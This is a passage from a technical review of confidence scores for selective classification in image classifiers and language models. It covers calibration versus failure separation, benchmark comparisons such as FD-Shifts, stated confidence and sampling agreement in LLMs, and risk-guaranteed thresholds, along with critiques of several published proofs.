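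This doesn't contradict the invariance result, because using a separate temperature for each class doesn't apply a single mapping to the score. It can also change the predicted class. Suppose the logits are 3.0 for ape and 2.9 for bear, and the temperatures are 1.1 and 1.0. The scaled logits are 2.73 and 2.9, so the prediction changes from "ape" to "bear". A comparison with the original classifier then has to cover accuracy as well as separation.

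Ao and colleagues give another reason to correct underconfidence. If a system sends every prediction below a fixed confidence threshold to a human expert, an underconfident model sends too many correct ones. Calibration reduces that number, but lowering the threshold would too, so this benefit doesn't show that calibration improves separation.

### The gap to a perfect ordering

To find out what limits a selective classifier, Rabanser and Papernot compare it with one whose score orders the predictions perfectly. If the overall accuracy is $a$, the perfect ordering has an accuracy of 1 up to coverage $a$ and $a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. The selective-classification gap $\Delta(c)$ is that accuracy minus the classifier's actual accuracy on the predictions it accepts at coverage $c$. Averaged over all coverages, this gap equals the excess AURC.

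With $\eta(x)$ for the probability that the prediction for $x$ is correct, let $A_c$ be the inputs that the score accepts at coverage $c$, and $A_c^\star$ the inputs that ranking by $\eta$ would accept. Adding and subtracting the accuracy on $A_c^\star$ splits the gap exactly:

$$\Delta(c) = \underbrace{\overline{\text{acc}}(c) - \mathbb{E}[\eta \mid A_c^\star]}_{\text{unpredictability}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\eta \mid A_c^\star] - \mathbb{E}[\eta \mid A_c]}_{\text{ranking regret}}.$$

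Here $\overline{\text{acc}}(c)$ is the accuracy of the perfect ordering. Unpredictability remains even with the best possible score. Ranking regret is the accuracy lost because the score accepts the wrong inputs. The table gives unpredictability and ranking regret for the classifier with easy and hard inputs when its score is constant and it accepts inputs at random.

| Coverage | Perfect ordering | Ranking by $\eta$ | Constant score | Unpredictability | Ranking regret |
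|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 80% | 0.875 | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.125 | 0.050 |
| 100% | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 | 0 |

A strictly increasing recalibration changes neither the ranking regret nor the unpredictability. A score that separated easy inputs from hard ones would remove the ranking regret. Reducing the unpredictability would require changing the classifier or giving it more informative inputs.

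### Problems with the five-term bound

Rabanser and Papernot go on to bound the gap by a sum of five terms, so that developers can see which problem to fix. They define the main terms for two classes, coded 0 and 1. With $q(x)$ for the probability that the true class is 1, the terms are:

- label ambiguity, the average of $1 - \max(q, 1-q)$ over the accepted inputs, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier on them
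- approximation error, the average of $|\eta - q|$ over the accepted inputs, meant to show how far the classifier is from the best possible one
- ranking regret, as above
- sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ test predictions
- a remainder for imperfect training and for differences between training and test data.

The printed proof doesn't establish this bound. One step replaces unpredictability with the average difference, over accepted inputs, between $\eta$ and an indicator that is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. That average is zero, because $\eta$ is the probability of a correct prediction. If the step were valid, the gap would never exceed the ranking regret. In the example, however, ranking by $\eta$ has no ranking regret and still leaves a gap of 0.1 at 50% coverage.

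The bound itself can also fail. Suppose a classifier always answers "ape", and every photograph has a 30% chance of showing an ape and a 70% chance of showing a bear. At 30% coverage, a perfect ordering would be right every time and the classifier is right 30% of the time, so the gap is 0.70. If "ape" is coded as class 1, label ambiguity is 0.30 and both approximation error and ranking regret are zero. For a large test set without shift or training problems, the bound is then 0.30, which is smaller than the gap. Coding "bear" as class 1 instead raises approximation error to 0.40 and the bound to 0.70, but a valid bound can't depend on how the classes are coded.

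The exact split leads to a version that does hold. No accuracy exceeds 1, so unpredictability is at most the error rate on $A_c^\star$, and

$$\Delta(c) \le \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \max(q, 1-q) \mid A_c^\star\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\max(q, 1-q) - \eta \mid A_c^\star\big] + \text{ranking regret}.$$

The second term now measures the classifier's extra error compared with the best possible classifier, and the first two terms cover the inputs that the best ranking would accept. The original five terms are still a useful checklist of causes, but a developer shouldn't add up their values as an error budget.

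### What the experiments found

The experiments don't depend on the faulty proof. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and compared four systems. Temperature scaling consistently reduced the ECE of the softmax response but left the gap to a perfect ordering largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training, slightly reduced both. An ensemble of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. Averaging several networks can change the order of the predictions because the networks disagree more on some inputs than on others.

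Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether the networks contained information about their errors that the confidence score did not capture. They trained a small extra network to predict each error from the main network's internal features, and compared its squared error with that of the main network's confidence score. On CIFAR-10, the extra network predicted errors only slightly better than the confidence score. On CIFAR-100, it did much better than the softmax response, with or without temperature scaling, but barely better than self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs in 196 classes, its advantage was small only over the ensemble.

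These results connect separation to multicalibration, a stronger form of calibration that requires scores to be calibrated within many groups of inputs as well as overall. In the example with easy and hard inputs, a constant score of 0.7 meets only the overall requirement. If the groups include "easy" and "hard", multicalibration requires scores of 0.9 and 0.5, which also give the best separation. So better calibration improves separation if it applies to groups that have different error rates and that the original score did not distinguish.

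Rabanser and Papernot use this connection to derive a bound on ranking regret, but their derivation drops a factor of $1/c$, an omission that matters most at low coverage. Their experiment is better evidence than the bound for the claim that temperature scaling leaves useful information unused.

### Language models

Rabanser and Papernot ran a smaller set of multiple-choice tests on Google's Gemma 3 language models, with the probability of the first answer token as the confidence score. For the 4-billion-parameter model, temperature scaling again lowered the ECE without closing the gap. An ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both calibration and ranking.

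They also conclude that a larger model reduces the gap. The table shows their figures for two sets of questions, ARC-Challenge and MMLU. The last column gives the normalised AURC, converted from the excess AURC.

| Questions | Model size | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
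| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.37 |

The larger model's excess AURC is lower, but its normalised AURC is the same or slightly worse. The lower excess AURC therefore reflects the model's higher accuracy and isn't evidence that its confidence scores rank answers better.

The gap also varied greatly between questions. Rabanser and Papernot classed a quarter of the MMLU questions as easiest and a quarter as noisiest, and the smaller model's excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest and 0.316 on the noisiest. A random score has an excess AURC of at most 0.368 at any accuracy, so on the noisiest questions the model's confidence was little help in choosing which answers to accept.

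A language model can also learn to state its confidence through extra training, for instance with a reward based on the Brier score. Such a reward favours both calibration and separation, but a model can earn much of it without any separation. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, with equal numbers of each, and always states a confidence of 0.95:

| Stated confidence | Brier score | ECE | Failure AUROC |
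|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for every answer | 0.2725 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.70 for every answer | 0.2100 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 if easy, 0.50 if hard | 0.1700 | 0 | 0.738 |

The first change lowers every confidence by the same amount. This reduces the ECE to zero and accounts for 61% of the total improvement in the Brier score, but the AUROC stays at 0.5. Only the second change requires the model to tell easy questions from hard ones. Researchers who train a model this way therefore need to measure the AUROC as well as the ECE.

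Steyvers and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini extra training that raised its failure AUROC. The training must have done more than lower every stated confidence by the same amount, since that would have left the AUROC unchanged.

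## Comparing candidate scores

In two large tests of image classifiers, both from 2022, no elaborate score consistently did better than the softmax response. Recent tests of language models show clearer differences between scores, and combining two kinds of score often works better than using either alone.

### Scores for classifiers

The softmax response uses only the largest class probability, while entropy uses all of them. For class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the score is the negative entropy:

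$$\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k.$$

The softmax response and negative entropy always order predictions the same way when there are two classes, but they can order them differently when there are three. For example, a prediction with probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0 has an entropy of 0.67, and one with probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 has an entropy of 0.93. The softmax response ranks the second prediction higher, but negative entropy ranks the first higher.

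A third score is the largest logit, without the softmax step. Logits of 2 and 0 give a softmax response of 0.88, and so do logits of 12 and 10, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The largest logit, however, is 2 in the first case and 12 in the second. Jaeger and colleagues included this score because of earlier arguments that the size of the logits helps detect unseen classes.

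Dropout averaging runs the classifier $T$ times on the same image, with different random parts switched off each time. If pass $t$ gives class $k$ the probability $p_k^{(t)}$, the score is

$$\max_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_k^{(t)}.$$

This method predicts the class with the largest average probability, so it can also change the classifier's accuracy. A related score, mutual information, is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the separate passes. It is high when the passes disagree. If one pass gives 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.1 and 0.9, the mutual information is 0.37. If both passes give 0.5 and 0.5, the averaged probabilities are the same, but the mutual information is zero.

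ConfidNet is a second network that takes the classifier's internal representation of an image as input and estimates the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. In a failure, this probability is at most 0.5, because the wrongly predicted class has at least as high a probability. If ConfidNet's estimates were exact, every correct prediction with a softmax response above 0.5 would therefore score above every failure. Deep Gamblers and the method of DeVries and Taylor instead train the classifier to produce a confidence score along with its class probabilities.

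Distance scores measure how far an image's internal representation $h$ lies from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance score is

$$-\min_k\,(h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_k),$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average representation of class $k$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within classes. Using $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which training images of the same class already vary a lot. TrustScore divides the distance to the nearest training image outside the predicted class by the distance to the nearest one inside it. If these distances are 6 and 2, the score is 3.

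### Scores for language models

The probability of an answer with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ to a question $q$ is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

This product tends to favour short answers. P(True) avoids that by showing the model its own answer and asking whether it is correct. The score is

$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

If the next token is "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.2, P(True) is 0.75. Both scores require token probabilities, which not every provider offers.

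Stated confidence and agreement both need only the model's text. Agreement, also called self-consistency, is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and computes the entropy of the group sizes. Suppose ten answers to one question fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, and ten answers to another fall into groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Agreement is 0.6 for both, but semantic entropy is 0.90 for the first and 1.23 for the second.

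### How to compare scores fairly

A comparison should isolate the effect of the score as far as possible:

- Use the same classifier for every score that allows it. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, trained all their networks with dropout, even for scores that don't use it at test time. Otherwise, the effect of training with dropout could look like an effect of the score.
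- If a score changes the predictions, report accuracy beside the failure AUROC, with a joint measure such as AURC or AUGRC.
- Test on several datasets, with ordinary images, shifted images and unseen classes.
- Tune every score on validation data with similar effort, and train each network several times from different random starting points.
- Report an interval for the difference between two scores, based on resampled test images as well as repeated training runs.

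### The FD-Shifts study

Jaeger and colleagues called their benchmark FD-Shifts. It tests scores from formerly separate fields on the failures of the same kinds of classifier. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on each of six datasets:

| Training images | Convolutional network | Shifts with known classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, wildlife cameras | ResNet-50 | other camera locations | 40% of classes, held out |
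| BREEDS, ImageNet photographs | ResNet-50 | new varieties of each class | none |
| CAMELYON, microscope images of tissue | ResNet-50 | another hospital | none |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-13 | new varieties, corrupted images | CIFAR-10, SVHN, TinyImageNet |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-13 | corrupted images | CIFAR-100, SVHN, TinyImageNet |
| SVHN, house numbers | small network | none | 40% of classes, held out, and CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet |

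The corruptions came in 15 types and five strengths. The transformer was pretrained on ImageNet. Jaeger and colleagues compared 12 scores on the convolutional networks and nine on the transformer. For scores that used dropout, they averaged 50 passes. They usually averaged results over five training runs, but used ten on CAMELYON, where results were volatile, and two for the convolutional network on BREEDS.

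The table shows selected results for the convolutional networks. All values are AURC multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better.

| Test images | Softmax response | Dropout average | Largest logit | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 90.2 | 143 | 101 | 95.8 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 7.79 | 11.7 | 8.30 | 11.0 | 9.71 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 6.93 | 10.1 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 33.8 |
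| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 87.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 6.38 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.22 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 5.49 | 4.81 | 5.68 | 7.27 |
| iWildCam, other locations | 69.5 | 65.9 | 87.8 | 144 | 88.8 | 100 |
| CAMELYON, another hospital | 143 | 151 | 143 | 132 | 218 | 282 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 94.0 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 97.5 |
| iWildCam, unseen classes | 217 | 180 | 240 | 214 | 246 | 234 |
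| CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet | 321 | 318 | 270 | 285 | 291 | 338 |

The softmax response or its dropout average is usually best or close to best on known classes. ConfidNet's result on iWildCam is the clearest failure of a more elaborate score. ConfidNet's classifier was almost as accurate as the one behind the softmax response (76.0% versus 76.2%), but its failure AUROC was 70.8, compared with 89.1 for the softmax response. So ConfidNet's AURC of 143 comes from poor ranking.

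CAMELYON is an exception not mentioned in the study's general conclusion. ConfidNet's AURC there was half that of the softmax response at the same 94.0% accuracy, and its failure AUROC was 95.6 against 89.2. Deep Gamblers did even better on the ordinary images but much worse on those from another hospital. A developer working with tissue images might therefore reasonably prefer ConfidNet, though it would be a bad choice for wildlife cameras.

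The transformer results include the Mahalanobis distance:

| Test images | Softmax response | Dropout average | Largest logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 86.1 | 113 | 111 | 188 |
| BREEDS | 1.89 | 1.54 | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| CAMELYON | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 13.7 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| SVHN | 4.02 | 3.70 | 4.91 | 5.21 |
| iWildCam, other locations | 70.6 | 145 | 88.4 | 170 |
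| CAMELYON, another hospital | 62.5 | 304 | 61.0 | 95.1 |
| iWildCam, unseen classes | 267 | 163 | 271 | 360 |
| CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 | 238 | 240 | 226 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100 with SVHN | 456 | 490 | 452 | 470 |
| SVHN with CIFAR-100 | 53.2 | 52.7 | 52.0 | 49.2 |

Mahalanobis distance ranked first in seven of the 11 tests with unseen classes, but last of the nine scores on ordinary images from five of the six datasets. It also came last on iWildCam's unseen classes, so it isn't a safe choice even for detecting unseen classes. The AURC values in these tests are high partly because every image from an unseen class counts as a failure. For CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 images, even a perfect confidence score would have an AURC of about 189, so the 219 for Mahalanobis distance is closer to ideal than it seems.

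The dropout average's poor result at the second CAMELYON hospital reflects its classifier's low accuracy as well as its ranking. That classifier was 60.5% accurate there, compared with 83.4% for the one behind the softmax response. Jaeger and colleagues chose the learning rate and whether to train with dropout separately for each score, so the gap may come from training rather than averaging.

They also found that mutual information had no advantage on unseen classes, where it was expected to work best because it measures the model's own uncertainty. On iWildCam's unseen classes, the convolutional network's AURC was 218 with mutual information and 175 with the average entropy of the passes, which should reflect noise in the data.

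FD-Shifts also has a clear case where calibration and separation rank two scores in opposite order. On ordinary iWildCam images, the transformer's distance score had an ECE of 0.05 and a failure AUROC of 67.7, while the softmax response had an ECE of 0.19 and a failure AUROC of 86.5. The ECE comparison is uneven because Jaeger and colleagues recalibrated the distance score, which isn't a probability, but not the softmax response. Even so, a user who chose by ECE here would get much worse separation.

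The main results are averages without intervals, so small differences, such as 5.22 against 5.23 on CIFAR-10, don't establish an order.

### Why ConfidNet's advantage reversed

According to Jaeger and colleagues, the original ConfidNet paper reported a higher failure AUROC than dropout averaging on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They reproduced that result, but dropout averaging also made the classifier more accurate:

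| Images | Score | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConfidNet | 94.3% | 94.2 | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout average | 94.5% | 94.1 | 5.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | ConfidNet | 73.3% | 88.9 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout average | 75.5% | 87.5 | 67.0 |

On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet separates failures better by 1.4 points, but dropout averaging makes about 22 fewer errors per 1,000 images. Dropout averaging has the better AURC because AURC reflects both failure separation and accuracy. It also does better on AUGRC, which leaves out the extra weight that AURC gives to confident errors. The AUGRC formula gives 53 per 1,000 predictions for dropout averaging and 57 for ConfidNet, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, the gap is too small to matter much.

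ConfidNet still ranks predictions better on CIFAR-100 when the classifiers are equally accurate. In the study's test of numerical rounding, the softmax response of a network with the same 73.3% accuracy had an AURC of 77.4, worse than ConfidNet's 72.7. The softmax response's 70.2 in the main results came from a network trained without dropout, which was 75.1% accurate. So for a developer who can't change the classifier's predictions, ConfidNet would have been better than the softmax response on CIFAR-100.

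### The test on medical images

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores on six medical datasets: tissue slides, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retina photographs. Besides the softmax response, dropout averaging, ConfidNet and TrustScore, they tested:

- DOCTOR, which uses the sum of the squared class probabilities.
- The Laplace approximation and SWAG, two ways of averaging over plausible settings of the network's weights.
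- DUQ, which scores an image by its distance to class centres.
- Ensembles of three separately trained networks.

Bernhardt and colleagues trained each network from five random starting points. To keep accuracy from influencing the comparison, they used the failure AUROC and the share of failures accepted at the threshold that accepts 80% of correct predictions. No other score consistently did better than the softmax response across the six datasets. The result was the same when they repeated the test with two other network designs, leaving out the scores that took a lot of computation to train. Jaeger and colleagues chose a metric that accuracy does influence, and they also found the softmax response hard to beat.

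A more accurate classifier doesn't always have a better confidence score. Ensembles raised accuracy on the kidney cells (from 66.3% with one network to 68.2%), tissue slides and CT scans, but they didn't consistently improve the separation of failures from correct predictions. TrustScore did well on some datasets and much worse on the kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes overlapped more in the network's internal representation. It uses a ratio of distances to the nearest images, which is less informative when those images come from mixed classes.

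Some of these comparisons are weak. The ultrasound test set had about 156 images, and the classifier got roughly 40 of them wrong. With so few failures, Hanley and McNeil's approximation gives a standard error of about 0.04 for an AUROC of 0.80. DUQ also needed its own classifier, which was only 56% accurate on ultrasound, compared with 74% for the standard one. The failure AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, but the threshold that accepts 80% of correct predictions also accepts many errors.

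### A newer score for images with text

Both 2022 studies tested classifiers with fixed lists of classes. A model that writes captions has no such list, so it has no softmax response over all possible answers. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores captions with a separate model, such as CLIP, which turns images and texts into vectors that lie close together when they match. The simplest score is the cosine similarity between the image and caption vectors. The reasoning is that a second model is unlikely to place a wrong caption close to the image.

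Sarkar and colleagues found plain similarity between an image and its caption to be a weak confidence score on its own, partly because it varies between equally good pairs. Their improved version retrieves similar images with captions from a reference collection and averages the vectors of those captions. It compares the new caption with this average, then adjusts the result using the similarities of plausible but wrong captions. They report that the new score achieved better AURC than plain similarity and other baselines on captioning, image-text matching and fine-grained classification, without extra training.

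### Stated confidence and agreement

Del and colleagues tested how stated confidence and agreement improve with more samples, using three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 sets of questions. The score always applied to the most common answer. When they drew several samples, they averaged the stated confidence over those that gave that answer. They also tested the plain average of stated confidence and agreement.

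The table shows the mean failure AUROC in percent, with the bootstrap standard deviation. A 95% interval would extend about two standard deviations on each side of the mean.

| Subject | Samples | Stated confidence | Agreement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 71.3 ± 2.6 | – | – |
| Mathematics | 2 | 73.4 ± 2.8 | 70.6 ± 2.1 | 84.2 ± 1.9 |
| Mathematics | 5 | 79.7 ± 2.3 | 76.1 ± 2.6 | 86.8 ± 1.7 |
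| Mathematics | 8 | 81.4 ± 1.9 | 79.4 ± 1.6 | 88.4 ± 0.9 |
| Science and engineering | 1 | 73.8 ± 0.4 | – | – |
| Science and engineering | 2 | 75.8 ± 0.4 | 66.6 ± 0.4 | 80.2 ± 0.3 |
| Science and engineering | 5 | 77.9 ± 0.3 | 73.2 ± 0.3 | 81.5 ± 0.3 |
| Science and engineering | 8 | 78.3 ± 0.2 | 75.5 ± 0.3 | 82.0 ± 0.2 |
| Humanities | 1 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | – | – |
| Humanities | 2 | 70.4 ± 0.4 | 63.3 ± 0.4 | 74.9 ± 0.3 |
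| Humanities | 5 | 72.3 ± 0.2 | 69.3 ± 0.3 | 76.4 ± 0.3 |
| Humanities | 8 | 72.6 ± 0.2 | 71.3 ± 0.2 | 77.0 ± 0.2 |

In all three subjects, and in 14 of the 17 question sets, the combined score with two samples beats either score alone with eight. The exceptions are law, the AIME mathematics competition and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In law, stated confidence was poor even with eight samples, at 59.4, while agreement reached 66.8. Using fewer samples can save a lot of computation, because each sample from a reasoning model can require a long chain of reasoning.

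Part of the gain comes from breaking ties. With two samples, agreement can only be 1 or 0.5, so stated confidence can order the questions that tie. Agreement also lowers the scores of some confident mistakes. Suppose two samples agree on one question with an average confidence of 0.80, and disagree on another, where the chosen answer has a confidence of 0.99. The combined scores are 0.90 and 0.745, so the first answer ranks higher. Changing the weights made little difference as long as both scores counted.

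Extra samples can also change the most common answer, and therefore which predictions are failures. Scores in rows with different numbers of samples aren't based on exactly the same predictions, so scores in the same row are more directly comparable.

The wording of the confidence request also affects AUROC. In a separate test with six methods, simply asking the model for its confidence gave an AUROC of 73.2 in mathematics. Asking it to reflect on its certainty, as in the main tests, gave 69.4. Having it reread its reasoning and check the steps gave 73.8 but requires an extra pass.

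### Comparing two routes to an answer

Agreement between samples misses mistakes that a model makes every time. *Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) instead compares answers reached by two routes. For example, the model first answers "Who was president when World War 2 ended?" directly. It then answers "When did World War 2 end?" and uses that date in a second question about who was president. The score measures how well the two final answers match.

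The comparison covered 12 language models and four sets of multi-step questions, with 403 to 625 questions in each set. For each question, every score applied to the same direct answer. Adding the new score to agreement among three samples raised the failure AUROC by 0.092 to 0.164, depending on the question set, and every 95% interval excluded zero.

Bottman and colleagues describe this as a comparison at equal compute because each score takes three calls to the model. But the combined system needs both scores, so it takes about twice as many calls as agreement alone. The comparison with agreement among ten samples is fairer, and the gains there were smaller but still positive on all four sets. The main test also relied on people to split the questions into steps. In another test, five newer reasoning models supplied the steps in their own reasoning. The gains were positive in all 16 comparisons,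 and the intervals excluded zero in 12 of them.

### Confidence before and after solving

A model can also state its confidence before it tries to answer. Sahil Kale's *Beyond calibration* (2026), which is separate from the 2022 paper on grouping loss with the same title, compared confidence stated before and after answering. Each model first estimated how likely it was to solve a problem, without solving it. It then answered, read its answer, and gave the probability that the answer was correct. Both scores concern the same answers, so they can be compared directly.

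Kale tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles. The table includes 95% bootstrap intervals.

| Model and questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.567 ± 0.053 | 0.606 ± 0.051 | 0.195 ± 0.027 | 0.194 ± 0.021 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.719 ± 0.047 | 0.751 ± 0.048 | 0.381 ± 0.041 | 0.315 ± 0.045 |
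| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.679 ± 0.055 | 0.690 ± 0.049 | 0.483 ± 0.039 | 0.286 ± 0.041 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.656 ± 0.055 | 0.703 ± 0.046 | 0.071 ± 0.023 | 0.077 ± 0.024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.500 ± 0.092 | 0.791 ± 0.085 | 0.188 ± 0.061 | 0.108 ± 0.064 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.767 ± 0.057 | 0.695 ± 0.049 | 0.341 ± 0.051 | 0.472 ± 0.053 |

In mathematics, Claude's confidence before solving a problem was no better than chance at identifying its errors, but its confidence afterwards separated errors from correct answers fairly well. This is the only change in AUROC for which the two intervals don't overlap. In logic, Claude's AUROC fell after solving, though the intervals overlap, and its calibration clearly got worse. GPT-5.4's calibration in logic was much better after solving, while its AUROC was almost the same. An interval for each paired difference would show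 more precisely which of the smaller changes are real.

The models could write at most 450 tokens at a time, which may have cut off some longer solutions. Part of Claude's gain in mathematics could come from this limit, because an unfinished answer is an obvious case for lower confidence.

Kale also tested 201 questions in Marathi, an Indian language, about local events. Confidence after answering had an AUROC of only 0.579 for GPT-5.4 and 0.616 for Claude. Translating the standard questions into Marathi had changed calibration much less. This suggests that unfamiliar facts caused more trouble than the language, although the two question sets also differed in other ways.

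Two people also sorted 200 wrong answers by type of error. Answers with invented facts had the highest average confidence, at 0.84 before answering and 0.76 after, so these errors would be the most likely to pass a threshold on stated confidence.

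## Setting a threshold, and when a probability is needed

A user can set a threshold on any score that separates failures from correct predictions, even if its values aren't probabilities. The values need to be accurate probabilities when the threshold changes from case to case, or when someone reads the score as the chance that a prediction is right.

### Thresholds for a target coverage

To accept a chosen share of predictions, we sort the scores of a validation set from highest to lowest and set the threshold at the score where that share is reached. For the ten ape-and-bear photographs, a coverage of 60% puts the threshold at the sixth-highest score, 0.84. Finding the threshold requires no failure labels, because coverage depends only on the scores. We then use the labels to compute the selective risk at that threshold, which is one in six.

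Coverage on new inputs will differ slightly from the target by chance. With 1,000 validation predictions and a target of 60%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points.

### Thresholds for a target error rate

The simplest way to meet a target error rate is to compute the selective risk at every threshold on the validation set and choose the lowest threshold that meets the target. For the photographs and a target of 20%, this gives a threshold of 0.77, which accepts seven predictions, one of them wrong. But one error in seven is weak evidence that the true error rate meets the target, because even if the true rate were 52%, a sample of seven would contain at most one error about 5% of the time.

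A larger validation set doesn't remove the problem. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, points out that this rule sets the threshold where the measured error rate just reaches the target, so the true rate is about as likely to be above the target as below it. A safer rule compares an upper bound on the true error rate with the target.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv built such a rule, called selection with guaranteed risk (SGR). It takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, $m$ labelled validation predictions, a target risk $r^*$ and a probability $\delta$ with which the guarantee may fail. It then searches for a threshold:

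1. Sort the predictions by score and place the threshold in the middle.
2. Count the accepted predictions, $n$, and the failures among them, $e$.
3. Find the upper bound $b$ on the true selective risk by solving
$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}, \qquad k = \lceil \log_2 m\rceil.$$
4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, lower the threshold to accept more predictions. Otherwise, raise it. In both cases, move to the middle of the remaining range.
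5. Repeat until $k$ thresholds have had their turn, then return the last one with its bound.

With 5,000 validation predictions, the search takes 13 steps. The first threshold accepts 2,500 predictions, and the next accepts 3,750 or 1,250, depending on the first bound.

The left side of the equation is the probability of seeing $e$ or fewer failures if the true error rate were $b$. A true rate above $b$ would make so few failures very unlikely. Dividing $\delta$ by $k$ accounts for the added chance, at each step, of being misled by the sample.

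The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the validation set, the true selective risk at every threshold in the search is at most the bound computed for that threshold. It assumes that the validation set and future inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. It holds for any score, even an uncalibrated or poor one, though a poor score may leave the bound far from the target. The bound at the last threshold can also exceed the target, so the user has to check it before relying on that threshold. The guarantee covers the average error rate among accepted predictions and does not extend to single predictions or subgroups.

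The published proof is a sketch and has a gap. It treats each threshold as fixed, but after the first step, the search uses the labels to choose the next threshold. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of steps therefore doesn't cover all the thresholds the search could have reached. A stricter alternative is to fix a list of candidate thresholds in advance and divide $\delta$ by the length of the list.

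On CIFAR-100, with a target error rate of 15% and $\delta = 0.001$, the chosen threshold accepted 67.5% of the held-out pictures, and 13.3% of those were wrong. The held-out error rate stayed below the published bound in all of Geifman and El-Yaniv's tests, but the published bounds are lower than the formula gives. In the CIFAR-100 validation half, the threshold accepted about 3,270 of about 5,000 pictures, with 446 errors. For these counts, the formula gives a bound of about 16%, which is above the target, while the paper reports 14.98%. The experiments therefore support the method at a lower confidence level than the stated 99.9%.

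### What a guarantee costs

A threshold can be guaranteed to meet a target error rate $r^*$ only if it accepts enough predictions. If none of the $n$ accepted predictions is wrong, the guarantee for a single threshold requires $(1-r^*)^n \le \delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, that takes 59 accepted predictions for a target of 5% and 299 for 1%. Each error among the accepted predictions raises the number required.

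*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) fixed its thresholds in advance for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.9% accuracy. There were 315 combinations of score, threshold and validation-set size, so each bound allowed a failure probability of 0.05/315. The table shows how many test images each score could accept with a guaranteed error rate of at most 5%. The combined score is a logistic regression on the softmax response, entropy and a feature distance.

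| Score | Failure AUROC | Coverage, 250 labels | Coverage, 500 labels | Coverage, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Combined score | 0.881 | none | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Feature distance | 0.822 | none | none | 62.0% |

Worse separation reduces coverage, especially when labels are scarce, and better calibration didn't make up for the loss. The combined score had a slightly lower ECE than a version without the distance (0.019 versus 0.026), but the version without the distance reached 84.8% coverage with 1,000 labels. These results come from a single training run.

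The bounds were also conservative. With entropy and 1,000 labels, the threshold accepted 846 validation images with 15 errors (1.8%). The bound was 4.0%, and the error rate on accepted test images was 2.05%.

### When future inputs differ from the validation set

Jaeger and colleagues tested a threshold rule that does not need calibrated scores, using ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 with a target risk of 15%. The guarantee held on ordinary test images but began to fail as the images became more corrupted. The rule used labels only from ordinary images, so it could not detect this failure.

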